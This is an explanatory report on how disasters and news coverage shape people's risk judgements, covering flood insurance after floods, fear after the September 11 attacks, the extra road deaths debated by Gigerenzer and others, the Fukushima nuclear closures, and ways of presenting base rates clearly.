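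Homeowners in the same media market as a flood reacted just as much whether they lived near it or far away, and the market around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada. Homeowners also reacted no more strongly when the flood hit the county whose flood history was most like their own, even though someone else's flood can be useful evidence if it happened nearby or in a place with a similar record. Communities close to a flood but in a different market mostly didn't react, except those in the county next door.

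This is good evidence that people take precautions after hearing about a disaster even when it gives them little information about their own risk, but it doesn't prove that television was responsible. People may have heard about the flood from friends, since they probably have more friends in their own market than outside it. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) cites a study by Hu, which found that people buy flood insurance after floods hit friends who live far away. Insurance companies may also advertise more while a flood is in the news, since they earn money on each policy.

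### Forgetting or moving away

Gallagher tested whether people following Bayes' rule would buy insurance in this pattern. Full-information updating, which gives every past year equal weight, predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. According to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), purchases took about 15 years to return to normal, and full-information updating predicts that they would take about 15 years longer. The observed 15 years exceeds Gallagher's nine partly because an effect can become too small to detect before it disappears. Discounted updating, which gives older floods less weight, matched the purchases much better. The availability heuristic would also fit, since a recent flood is easier to recall.

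Forgetting could explain why fewer people hold flood insurance as the years pass after a flood, but so could migration. Residents who lived through the flood might keep their insurance while newcomers, who have seen only dry years, don't buy any. Gallagher calculated that an average of 5.5 percent of a county's population moved each year, and simulated what would happen if newcomers knew only about floods since their arrival. For many starting beliefs, the simulation matched the insurance data without assuming that people gave less weight to older floods.

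Departures explain only part of the decline in the simulation. If 5.5 percent of residents leave each year, about 60 percent of those who saw a flood are still there nine years later. The rest of the decline comes from dry years, because someone with only a few years of evidence lowers their estimate of the risk noticeably after each year without a flood.

The evidence that migration explains the decline in insurance after a flood is mixed. Purchases rose equally in growing and shrinking communities, then fell quickly in the growing ones and stayed nearly level in the shrinking ones. We would expect this if newcomers, who hadn't lived through the flood, were less likely to buy insurance. But people who know less of a place's flood history should also react most strongly to a new flood, and purchases didn't jump more in counties with more migration. Gallagher had only the total number of policies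 in each community, so he couldn't tell whether a policy ended because its owner had sold the house or had stopped worrying. Records of individual homeowners would help to separate the two.

### Later studies of floods

Some of the rise may come from an insurance rule rather than from changed beliefs. Homeowners who receive federal disaster aid have to hold flood insurance for three years. According to Petkov and Ortega, a 2017 study by Kousky found that policies rose by 7 to 14 percent in the year after a major storm and returned to normal after three years. Kousky attributed most of the increase to this rule. The rule can't explain why homeowners in unflooded communities bought insurance, though, because they had no flood damage.

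Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, separated the two explanations by comparing New York homes on either side of the edge of a flood zone after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The zone is the area where official maps put the yearly chance of a flood at 1 percent or more. Before the storm, homes inside the zone had about 78 flood insurance policies per 100 houses, and those just outside had about 26. Sandy flooded roughly 30 percent of the buildings within 250 meters outside the zone, about a third of the rate inside.

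Insurance purchases rose sharply in both areas. Inside the zone, the types of policy people bought suggest they were mostly meeting the aid requirement, and the increase was gone after three years. Outside the zone, the increase lasted. Petkov and Ortega conclude that homeowners there, many of them flooded for the first time, had raised their estimates of the risk. That makes sense if they had thought they were safe because the map left them out, while people inside the zone learned little new.

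The increase may also have lasted because policies outside the zone were cheap, or because people renewed them out of habit. The study covers only one storm in one city.

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, looked across the country at places where flood insurance is voluntary. They found a 7 percent rise in the year after a declared flood, and it faded sooner in inland states than in those on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts. Here is how long the increase lasted in each study:

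| Study | Homeowners | Increase gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Flooded communities | 9 years |
| Gallagher | Unflooded communities in the same television market | 6 years |
| Choi and colleagues | Places where insurance is voluntary | 5 years |
| Petkov and Ortega | Inside New York's flood zone | 3 years |
| Petkov and Ortega | Just outside New York's flood zone | Still present about a decade later |

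These durations are imprecise because a shrinking effect becomes undetectable sooner in a study with less data. But all the national studies found a rise that faded within a decade.

Choi and colleagues also found that a flood had a much larger effect when another had occurred the year before. Neither updating rule predicts this, because under both a second flood adds about as much to the estimated risk as the first did. People may have concluded from two floods in a row that the danger was growing, or the second flood may have persuaded people who had nearly bought insurance after the first.

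### Fear of terrorism after September 11

Insurance purchases give only indirect evidence about beliefs, but researchers can ask people about them directly in surveys. In November 2001, psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff and Jennifer Lerner asked 973 Americans how likely various events were in the next 12 months. The researchers made some respondents more fearful and others angrier. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and led them to plan more precautions, according to *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*.

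*More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reports that a representative sample of Americans put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack at 20 percent on average, and the average American's at 48 percent. The first figure implies that about 57 million Americans would be directly affected within a year. The two figures also contradict each other, because the average of everyone's own risk is the average American's risk. Psychologists have found for many dangers that most people think they are safer than others. Some respondents who gave answers near 50 percent may also have meant only that they had no idea.

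The fear was partly local. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, found that people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates for terrorism than people farther away, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.10). Distance made no clear difference to their estimates for catching flu, being a victim of other violent crime or dying from any cause. Living near the attacks therefore didn't make people gloomier about risks in general, whereas reading a sad newspaper report did in Johnson and Tversky's experiment. It may have been reasonable to expect terrorists to return to the same targets. But the difference appeared only among men, adults, white people and Republicans.

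People surveyed in 2002 thought terrorist attacks less likely than people had in 2001, according to Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005). *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) found that these changes were consistent with what people said had happened to them personally. A year without another major attack is evidence of lower risk, so some decline was justified. But nobody had asked the same people before September 11, so the surveys can't show how far the attacks had raised their estimates or whether the estimates had returned to normal.

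People's memories can't fill this gap. When the researchers asked people in 2002 to recall their answers from 2001, they recalled more optimistic answers than they had given. In *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005) questioned people between 2002 and 2004, and more than half said their estimates of the risk had not risen after September 11. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think most of these people misremembered, because government spending and insurance markets suggest that estimates rose a lot. But that evidence is about officials and insurers, and some ordinary people may not have changed their minds. The 2002 survey is stronger evidence of misremembering because it compared people's memories with their earlier answers.

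*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which perceived risk also fell with time, even after failed attacks. *Pre- and post-pandemic risk perceptions and worries*, based on surveys of Norwegians, cites earlier findings that people worry more only briefly after a disaster or terrorist attack, and only about the place where it happened. In its own data, perceived risk for most hazards was lower in 2022 than before the COVID-19 pandemic, with infectious disease the exception.

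Concern about terrorism in the United States didn't always fade. According to the Cato Institute, the small share of Americans concerned about attacks in their own community was, if anything, slightly higher in 2011 than in many earlier years. People can keep worrying about attacks long after they stop expecting one soon. Unlike a flood, terrorism also stayed in the news, with two wars and new attacks abroad.

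### Air safety after the Washington collision

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled Americans about flying in January 2024 (*Despite recent safety incidents, most adults think air travel is generally safe*, AP-NORC, 2024) and again about ten days after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. *Poll says Americans are feeling more jittery about flying* (Sanders, 2025) reports that the share who called flying safe fell from 71 to 64 percent between the two polls, and the share who called it unsafe rose from 12 percent to about 20.

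A seven-point drop is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) gives a margin of error of 4.1 points for the second poll, and the first had a margin of 4.0, so the margin for the difference is about 5.7. The first poll, in 2024, also came shortly after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet, so trust in flying may already have dipped.

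The collision can't explain the whole change. If people had simply been counting deaths, Republicans, Democrats and independents should all have moved in the same direction. But Republicans' views of air safety didn't change, Democrats' slipped a little, and the share of independents who called flying safe fell from about six in ten to four in ten. Between the two polls, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, blamed diversity programmes for the crash and assured people that flying was safe. Trust in federal agencies to keep flying safe fell from 62 to 55 percent, with declines among Democrats and independents but not Republicans. Trust in pilots and airlines didn't change.

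Two later polls suggest that most people remained confident. CBS News' *Most Americans say flying is safe, particularly those who do it often* (2025) reports that in March 2025, two months after the collision, most people rated the safety record of commercial airlines as good or excellent, about as many as in 2014. But the 2014 poll came weeks after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared, so both ratings may have been lower than usual. The Points Guy's *Fear of flying* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,210 adults, conducted for a travel website a year after the collision.

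| Poll | Share calling flying safe |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC, January 2024 | 71% |
| AP-NORC, February 2025 | 64% |
| CBS News, March 2025 | about 70% |
| The Points Guy, February 2026 | 74% |

Three polls with different samples can't establish that there was a small dip and a recovery, though the numbers look like one. The Points Guy's own comparison has a similar weakness. The share who thought flying unsafe fell from 28 percent in 2025 to 11 percent in 2026, but a different company ran the first poll. AP-NORC's figure for February 2025 was about 20 percent, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from the change of pollster.

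In the 2026 poll, 74 percent called flying safe, but 46 percent of flyers said that recent incidents had made them more nervous. Among those who knew about the incidents, 3 percent said they were cancelling trips, 5 percent were delaying them and 13 percent were choosing another way to travel. People who say they have become more nervous may be misremembering how they felt before, as people did about terrorism. None of the polls included a question about how many people die in airline crashes, so they can't show whether the collision changed how common people think such deaths are.

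### Where people go after a mass shooting

In *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity*, Cuellar and Jung (2025) used phone location data to count weekly visits to about 153,000 shops, restaurants, schools and other places within five miles of 42 American mass shootings between 2018 and 2022. The counts ran from ten weeks before each shooting to 20 weeks after. The shootings killed 279 people in all, or about one American in six million a year.

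Visits fell at the places nearer to the shooting. Farther away, they fell slightly at first, then rose above their old level after about six weeks, so many people seem to have moved their shopping and leisure farther from the shooting. By the fifth week, the nearer places had lost an average of about six visits each. Cuellar and Jung call this a fall of about 30 percent because the median place had 20 visits a week. The true percentage is probably smaller. It would be fairer to divide the average loss by the average number of visits, which is likely to be well above 20 because busy places pull it up.

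To test the effect of publicity, Cuellar and Jung counted online news articles in the week after each shooting and compared shootings above and below the median. Visits shifted more after the heavily covered shootings. But those were probably also the deadliest or most shocking, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the news from that of the event. Cuellar and Jung also understate the uncertainty, because they calculate margins of error as if each shop were separate evidence, even though all the shops near one shooting share the same event.

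Cuellar and Jung cite an Italian study of the arrival of digital television, which reached different parts of the country at different times and reduced people's exposure to channels that carried a lot of crime news. People then became less concerned about crime. The timing didn't depend on how worried each viewer already was, so this is stronger evidence that news affects concern than a survey comparing people who follow crime news with people who don't.

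Visits don't show what people believed about the danger. Some people may have stayed away because police had closed the street, and others because going back was painful. Cuellar and Jung attribute the shift to trauma, since a second mass shooting in the same place is extremely unlikely. Two months later, people were still going to different parks and gyms, but visits to day-care centres had hardly changed, presumably because it is hard to find another one.

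The gap between near and far places was still growing in the 17th week, so this reaction showed no sign of fading. But 20 weeks is a short time, and flood insurance purchases were also still rising at that stage.

### Why people neglect a danger between events

According to estimates that Choi and colleagues cite, more than two thirds of the American properties exposed to floods have no flood insurance. Going without it isn't necessarily a mistake, since most homeowners pay premiums 30 to 40 percent higher than their expected damage, according to Gallagher. But if people always exaggerated rare dangers, we would expect most of these properties to be insured. The American Economic Association observes that people sometimes exaggerate small chances and sometimes ignore them entirely.

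Experience can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a risk. Suppose each house in a town has a 1 percent chance of flooding every year, and people judge the risk only by what has happened to their own house. Over ten years, about 90 percent of the houses (0.99¹⁰) stay dry, and their owners will estimate the chance at zero. The owners of the other 10 percent will estimate it at 10 percent or more, at least ten times the true figure. The average estimate across the town is correct, but most people underestimate the danger. Even after 30 years, 74 percent of the houses would still be dry.

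Psychologists call choices based on this kind of evidence "decisions from experience." In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked people to choose between gambles. Some read the exact odds, while others learned about each gamble by sampling its outcomes as many times as they liked. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while samplers tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Most samplers stopped after a few tries, so many had seen the rare outcome less often than the odds implied, or never.

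This may explain why the same person can be complacent for years and then alarmed. A homeowner who has seen only dry years is like someone who stopped sampling early. When a disaster happens, the news gives everyone an example, including people who have never experienced one. Once the coverage stops, each uneventful year adds to their own experience of safety. However, the experiment involved small sums of money, and it measured choices rather than beliefs, which can differ because a homeowner might know that floods happen and still not buy insurance.

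Polls by AP-NORC in 2024 and CBS News in 2025 found that frequent flyers were more likely to call air travel safe. Their own safe flights may reassure them, but people who already feel safe also fly more, so these polls can't show how much of the difference comes from experience.

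## Do people put themselves in greater danger by avoiding what they fear?

Some precautions put people in greater danger. Buying flood insurance after a flood only costs money, but many Americans drove instead of flying after September 11, 2001, which is the best-known example of a dangerous precaution. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer argued that the resulting extra road deaths outnumbered the 256 passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

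The argument depends on four claims: Americans flew less, they drove more, more people died on the roads, and the extra deaths happened because people drove instead of flying. The evidence is strong for the drop in flying and weakest for the claim that it led to the extra deaths.

### Less flying and more driving

Americans flew 20 percent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent fewer in November and 12 percent fewer in December, according to a 2006 article by Gigerenzer. Fear of another hijacking probably explains much of the drop, but new security checks had also made flying slower, and the country was in recession.

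In the first eight months of 2001, before the September 11 attacks, Americans drove 0.9 percent more miles than in the same months of 2000. From October to December the increase was 2.8 percent. It stayed near 3 percent until the following September, then fell to 0.5 percent. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic, the increase rose from 1 percent before the attacks to 5.2 percent in the last three months of the year.

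Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) doubted that the increase in driving after the September 11 attacks was unusual. They found that from 1970 to 2004, driving in a given month was on average 2.91 percent higher than in the same month a year earlier (cited in Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019, *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*). By that standard, growth in driving was normal in the autumn of 2001 and unusual in the months before the attacks.

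Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied with figures for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles in the average state, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. They also pointed out that Su and colleagues' test used only nine data points, too few to detect an increase reliably. So people probably did drive more, and the jump on rural interstates would be expected if some were replacing flights.

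### Why the estimates of deaths differ

Gigerenzer subtracted the 1996 to 2000 average for each month from that month's number of fatal crashes. In the 2006 article he subtracted nine more per month, because fatal crashes were already nine a month above average before the attacks. That left 317 extra fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002. Multiplying the total by 1.06 deaths per fatal crash gives 1,595 deaths.

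The road safety researchers Sivak and Flannagan estimated that there were 1,018 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon used a statistical model that allowed for time trends, weather and road conditions.

| Estimate | Extra road deaths | Period | Compared with |
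|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | 353 | October to December 2001 | The same months of 1996–2000 |
| Sivak and Flannagan, 2004 | 1,018 | October to December 2001 | 2000, adjusted for the change from 2000 to 2001 in January to August |
| Gigerenzer, 2006 | 1,595 | October 2001 to September 2002 | The same months of 1996–2000, plus nine crashes a month |
| Blalock and colleagues, 2009 | 327 a month | Late 2001 | The model's prediction |

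The choice of baseline probably explains most of the gap between 353 and 1,018. The last three months of 2000 were unusually safe, with 5.4 percent fewer deaths per mile than a year earlier, so any comparison that relies on 2000 alone makes the end of 2001 look worse. The state figures point the same way. In the average state, monthly road deaths at the end of 2001 were 1.11 per million people higher than a year earlier, which would come to about 950 deaths nationally over three months. (This is rough, because it counts Wyoming as much as California.)

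The economists' model gives an estimate of about 980 deaths over three months, close to Sivak and Flannagan's. The estimate also depends on the details of the model. The total attributed to the attacks is up to 2,300 deaths in the published article and about 2,170 in another version, which has 344 deaths a month.

Gigerenzer didn't test whether chance could explain the surplus of crashes. The surplus averaged about 125 crashes a month, while in the five earlier years the largest deviation from a calendar month's average was typically about 115. One month with a surplus that size would prove little, but the count was above the baseline in all twelve months.

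The timing fits the theory less well. The surplus grew from about 106 crashes a month in late 2001 to 132 a month in the first nine months of 2002, even though air travel had been recovering since October and the extra driving on rural interstates was fading too.

### Could the missing flights account for the deaths?

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how many people could have died because they drove instead of flying. Americans flew about 500 billion domestic passenger-miles in 2000, or 125 billion in three months. A 16 percent drop is 20 billion miles. If people had driven all of those miles, with 1.6 people to a car, they would have added about 12.5 billion vehicle-miles. At the 2001 rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, that would mean about 190 deaths.

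This estimate is only about half of Gigerenzer's 353 deaths and less than a fifth of Sivak and Flannagan's 1,018. It is also probably too high, since many people must have cancelled their trips, and interstates are safer than other roads. Driving increased by 2.8 percent instead of 0.9 percent, which comes to about 13 billion extra vehicle-miles over the three months. Switching from flying to driving could explain all of that increase only if nearly every mile not flown was driven instead.

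The model that produced the estimate of 327 additional deaths a month also implies that extra driving accounts for only about 185 of them, because miles driven rose by 4.8 percent and deaths by 8.5 percent. Driving itself must have become more dangerous to account for the rest.

### Who switched?

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, Oliver Kuss's reply to the 2004 article, raises a more basic objection. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a group. Suppose 100 people in a town give up a flight and the town's roads carry 100 extra long-distance drivers. The drivers may be the people who gave up flying, or they may be 100 others who drove because petrol had become cheaper, while the people who gave up flying stayed at home. The totals are the same either way, and petrol prices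 did fall by more than a quarter between September and December 2001. Kuss argues that only an analysis of the individual deaths could settle the question.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's state analysis offers some evidence that fear made people switch from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks. If it did, driving should have risen most where people were most afraid and where switching was easiest. The researchers used distance from New York as a proxy for fear and the length of major highways per inhabitant as a proxy for ease of driving. Driving rose more in states closer to New York and even more in states with a lot of highway, though only rural highways made a difference. Traffic deaths rose most where driving had risen most.

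That makes a coincidence between two national trends less likely, but the analysis still compared states rather than individual people. It had no measure of how much flying fell in each state, and cheaper petrol would also increase driving most in places with long, empty highways. The correlation between driving and deaths was moderate (0.42), so differences in driving accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in deaths between states.

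Evidence from the crashes is mixed. Deaths in crashes involving out-of-state drivers rose more than deaths involving local ones, which suggests longer trips. But Sivak and Flannagan found that most of the extra deaths happened on local roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of them. People driving to another city instead of flying would mostly have been on highways, where there are few pedestrians.

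Stress may explain some of these deaths. Su and colleagues found that road deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, the region where the attacks happened, and that citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs rose only there. Deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2 percent nationally in the last three months of 2001, and by 10.7 percent in the Northeast. If the only change had been that people drove more, deaths per mile should have stayed about the same. In Israel, Stecklov and Goldstein found that fatal accident rates rose by 35 percent starting three days after a terrorist attack, although few Israelis can have been driving instead of taking domestic flights.

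The distinction matters because, as Ayton and colleagues point out, a driver distracted by grief has not chosen a riskier way to travel. Warning people that driving is more dangerous than flying would not help that driver. Fear of flying probably killed some Americans on the roads, but if the calculation above is roughly right, it killed fewer than 200 in the last three months of 2001, and the attacks killed others by affecting how people drove.

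### Madrid and London

López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, examined train travel, highway traffic and fatal highway accidents after the March 2004 train bombings in Madrid. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but highway traffic fell instead of rising, and fatal highway accidents also fell.

Gigerenzer suggests that cars matter less in Spain than in the United States. Car ownership figures support this, as Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people in 2004 and the United States had 808 in 2001. A commuter who is afraid of a suburban train may also find it easier to take a bus or stay home than to drive. With only one attack to study, it is impossible to say which of these reasons mattered.

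In London, some people did seem to take up something more dangerous after bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people on July 7, 2005. Ayton and colleagues used the trend in earlier years to predict how many journeys and casualties there would have been without the attacks.

| | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground journeys, late June 2005 to March 2006 | 788.8 million | 733.2 million | −7.1% |
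| Cyclists counted on main roads, same period | 932,168 | 1,030,806 | +10.6% |
| Cyclist casualties, July to December 2005 | 1,390 | 1,604 | +15.4% |
| Car casualties, July to December 2005 | 7,674 | 7,502 | −2.2% |

Cycling in London killed about 153 people per billion trips in 2004, compared with about 9 on the Underground, where most deaths are suicides or follow trespassing on the line. People who switched from the Underground to a bicycle therefore did face more danger, but few can have done so. About 1.1 million people a day travelled into central London by Underground and only 18,000 by bicycle. A 7 percent drop in Underground passengers is about 78,000 people, and a 10.6 percent rise in cyclists is about 1,900, so at most about one in 40 of the people who stopped using the Underground started cycling. Those who switched to buses were using transport with an even lower death rate than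 the Underground.

The 214 extra cyclist casualties were also mostly injuries. About one in 200 of London's cyclist casualties died in a typical year, so we would expect about one extra death. Even if every missing Underground journey had become a bicycle trip, the difference in death rates between cycling and the Underground implies only about eight extra deaths over the nine months.

The evidence that the bombings caused the increase in cycling is also weaker than the tests imply. Ayton and colleagues treat each of hundreds of millions of journeys as independent, which makes chance look like a far less likely explanation than it is. Only one four-week period of Underground travel, one of cycling and one month of cyclist casualties fell outside their predicted range. The Underground ran a reduced service until August 4, which would have kept some passengers away whether or not they were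 afraid.

### Was it a mistake at the time?

Ayton and colleagues themselves raise the objection that nobody knew in October 2001 that there would be no more hijackings. Fourteen weeks after September 11, someone tried and failed to blow up an American airliner. Two weeks after the London bombings, there were four more attempted bombings, again on three underground trains and a bus. If the attacks had continued, people who changed how they travelled might have been right to do so.

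For the Americans, though, driving would have been safer only if the attacks had continued. At the 2023 death rate for people in cars, driving 500 billion passenger-miles kills about 2,650 people. Terrorists would have had to repeat September 11 about ten times a year to kill that many airline passengers. A careful traveller might have waited a few weeks to see what happened, but only a very pessimistic forecast would have justified driving across the country for a year.

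### Closing nuclear power stations after Fukushima

Governments can also avoid a danger on everyone's behalf. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan, and several reactors melted down. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its reactors off the grid, losing the source of about 30 percent of its electricity. To prevent blackouts, the government asked people to save power, especially by using less air conditioning in summer.

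He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimate that Japan's energy-saving campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year. They compared how much deaths rose on very hot days in places with high and low targets for cutting electricity use. In 2011, for example, the government asked the Tokyo region to cut its summer use by 15 percent, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. He and Tanaka also report that households in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas raised their air conditioners' average setting from 24.1 to 26.4°C in the first summer.

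The estimate assumes that nothing else changed how deadly hot weather was in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. That is plausible, because the targets depended largely on past reliance on nuclear power rather than on people's health. But the earthquake and tsunami disrupted life in some of the same regions, and 7,710 deaths is about 0.6 percent of all deaths in Japan each year, so a small error in the comparison could change the result a lot.

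Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) looked only at electricity prices and found that higher prices raised deaths in winter but not in summer. Their result and He and Tanaka's can both be right, because prices rose by only 5 to 6 percent a year. He and Tanaka calculate that this explains between 10 and 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and the campaigns explain most of the rest. Much of the summer deaths therefore came from how Japan handled the shortage, and a campaign that told older people to keep cool might have prevented some of them.

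Germany responded to Fukushima by speeding up the closure of its nuclear reactors. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that this cost €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution as power companies burned more fossil fuel. In 2019, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost at $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that $8.7 billion of that came from pollution, which implies a value of about $8 million per death.

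The comparison depends on what would have happened without the Fukushima accident. Germany had planned to close its reactors before 2011 and had only recently extended their lives, so Fukushima can't account for every closure. The yearly toll also shrinks as wind and solar power replace coal. Kharecha and Sato (2019), in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, found that emissions in both countries rose only a little after Fukushima because of record levels of renewable power and steady or falling energy use. They still conclude that both countries could have avoided many deaths by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power.

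If the phase-out did kill 1,100 people a year, Germany's reactors would have had to cause a severe accident every three or four years to be equally deadly, assuming each accident eventually killed 4,000 people, as the United Nations forum projected for the most exposed groups after Chernobyl. If each accident killed 30,000 people, the reactors would have had to cause one every 27 years. Accidents also lead to evacuations and abandoned land, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that even after allowing for the costs of an accident, policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk to justify the closures.

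People who drove instead of flying after September 11 bore most of the extra risk themselves. But in Japan and Germany, the people who died from heat or polluted air were not necessarily the ones who feared nuclear power.

### The safety that disasters buy

The alarm after a disaster can also save lives if it leads governments and companies to fix something, and a full account of its effects has to include those lives.

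Some safety measures cost far more for each life saved than regulators usually accept. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate by Stewart and Mueller that extra American spending on homeland security after September 11 cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, while regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million. Other measures may push people towards more dangerous alternatives. After a fatal train crash at Hatfield in England in October 2000, the rail regulator imposed speed limits that delayed trains on many routes, and some critics claimed that frustrated passengers then died on the roads.

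But crashes have also helped to make flying safer. After the crash of TWA Flight 800, the White House set up a commission, which Kuran and Sunstein criticized for its hasty antiterrorism measures. In 1997 the commission also called for the rate of fatal air accidents to be cut by 80 percent within ten years. From 1990 to 2000, accidents on American airlines killed about 90 people a year. From 2003 to 2023, by USAFacts' count, accidents on scheduled commercial flights killed about nine a year. If deaths had stayed at the earlier level, about 1,700 more people would have died over those 21 years. That is close to Gigerenzer's estimate of extra road deaths in the year after September 11, and far more than the number of road deaths that the drop in flying can explain.

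Alarm about crashes was only partly responsible for these improvements, because engineers and airlines would have made many of them anyway. The improvements also didn't require passengers to drive instead of fly, although an airline has a stronger reason to prevent a crash if it expects to lose customers after one.

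## What helps people and forecasters give base rates their due weight?

Warning people about bias didn't improve their estimates in the 1978 experiments. Researchers have since tried presenting base rates in forms that people find easier to use, and training forecasters to look for a base rate before considering the details of a case. Both help somewhat, but most tests of presentation last only a few minutes, and the main tests of training used political events rather than deaths.

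### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

Suppose a heart test flags a young athlete for a possible hidden defect. In this invented example, 0.3 percent of young athletes have the defect, and the test flags 80 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who don't. Many people given figures like these would conclude that the athlete probably has the defect, because 80 percent is much larger than 5 percent.

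Natural frequencies give the same information as counts of people from a single group. Of 10,000 young athletes, 30 have the defect, and the test flags 24 of them. The test also flags about 500 of the 9,970 healthy athletes. So only 24 of the roughly 524 flagged athletes, about one in 22, have the defect. Readers don't have to multiply by the base rate, because the counts already include it.

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of experiments that used problems like this one. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested people in business.

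| People tested | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the combined experiments | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |

These are large improvements, but most people still got the problems wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turned the counts back into percentages and tried to calculate with those. The experiments tested whether people could work out an answer with the numbers in front of them, not whether they would remember it a week later or feel less worried.

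### Stated denominators and pictures

People often compare numbers of deaths without noticing that the groups differ in size. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which people judged a drug's effect when 5 of 100 patients who took it had died, compared with 80 of 800 who hadn't taken it. The drug halved the death rate, from 10 to 5 percent, but comparing 5 deaths with 80 makes it look much more effective. Among people with weak number skills, 71 percent overestimated the effect, compared with 25 percent of people with strong ones.

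The simplest remedy is to give both rates per 100 people. Another is an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones highlighted, which also shows the people who were unharmed. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of ways to explain the risk of broken bones, icon arrays help even people with very weak number skills.

Bar graphs may work as well as icon arrays, though the best format may depend on the audience. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a systematic review that found both formats improved accuracy and neither was clearly better. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better. But in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised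 survey, people most often read the risk correctly from an icon array of 100 human figures.

None of these pictures works well for the rarest dangers. A grid of 100 figures can't show a one in 40 million chance of dying on a flight. A grid of 40 million figures, each in a five-millimetre square, would cover about 1,000 square metres, roughly four tennis courts.

Pictures of the statistics may not counter the effect of a story, either. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports experiments on a medical treatment, the largest with 1,539 people. Everyone in that experiment read the treatment's success rate, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an icon array and whether they read a negative anecdote. As the title suggests, the anecdotes still affected people's decisions.

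There is little evidence that presenting a statistic in a clearer format helps people beyond the session in which they see it. *Beyond Fracture Probability* states that the benefits of icon arrays last. But *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty* cites a clinical study in which people who saw an icon array recalled the exact figures worse a short time later than people who saw only numbers, though both groups remembered the general message about equally well. In Graeber and colleagues' product-review experiment, adding imagined details to a statistic slowed forgetting only modestly.

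### Advising frightened parents

In January 2023, Buffalo Bills player Damar Hamlin collapsed during a televised American football game after a blow to the chest stopped his heart. He survived. Fiedorek, Eble and Daily (2026), in *When Fear Feels Like Fact*, report that their pediatric heart clinics in Arkansas then saw a surge of anxious families, many with healthy children who had played sports safely for years. The collapse was almost no evidence about those children's hearts, since a blow of this kind can stop a healthy heart.

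The doctors recommend acknowledging the parents' fear before giving them any numbers, then explaining the risk with natural frequencies and familiar comparisons, discussing the risks of giving up sport, and deciding together what to do. Starting with the fear makes sense because people's worry about a risk may not match how common they think it is. Some parents already agree that the risk is tiny and still find it intolerable, so another statistic won't help them much.

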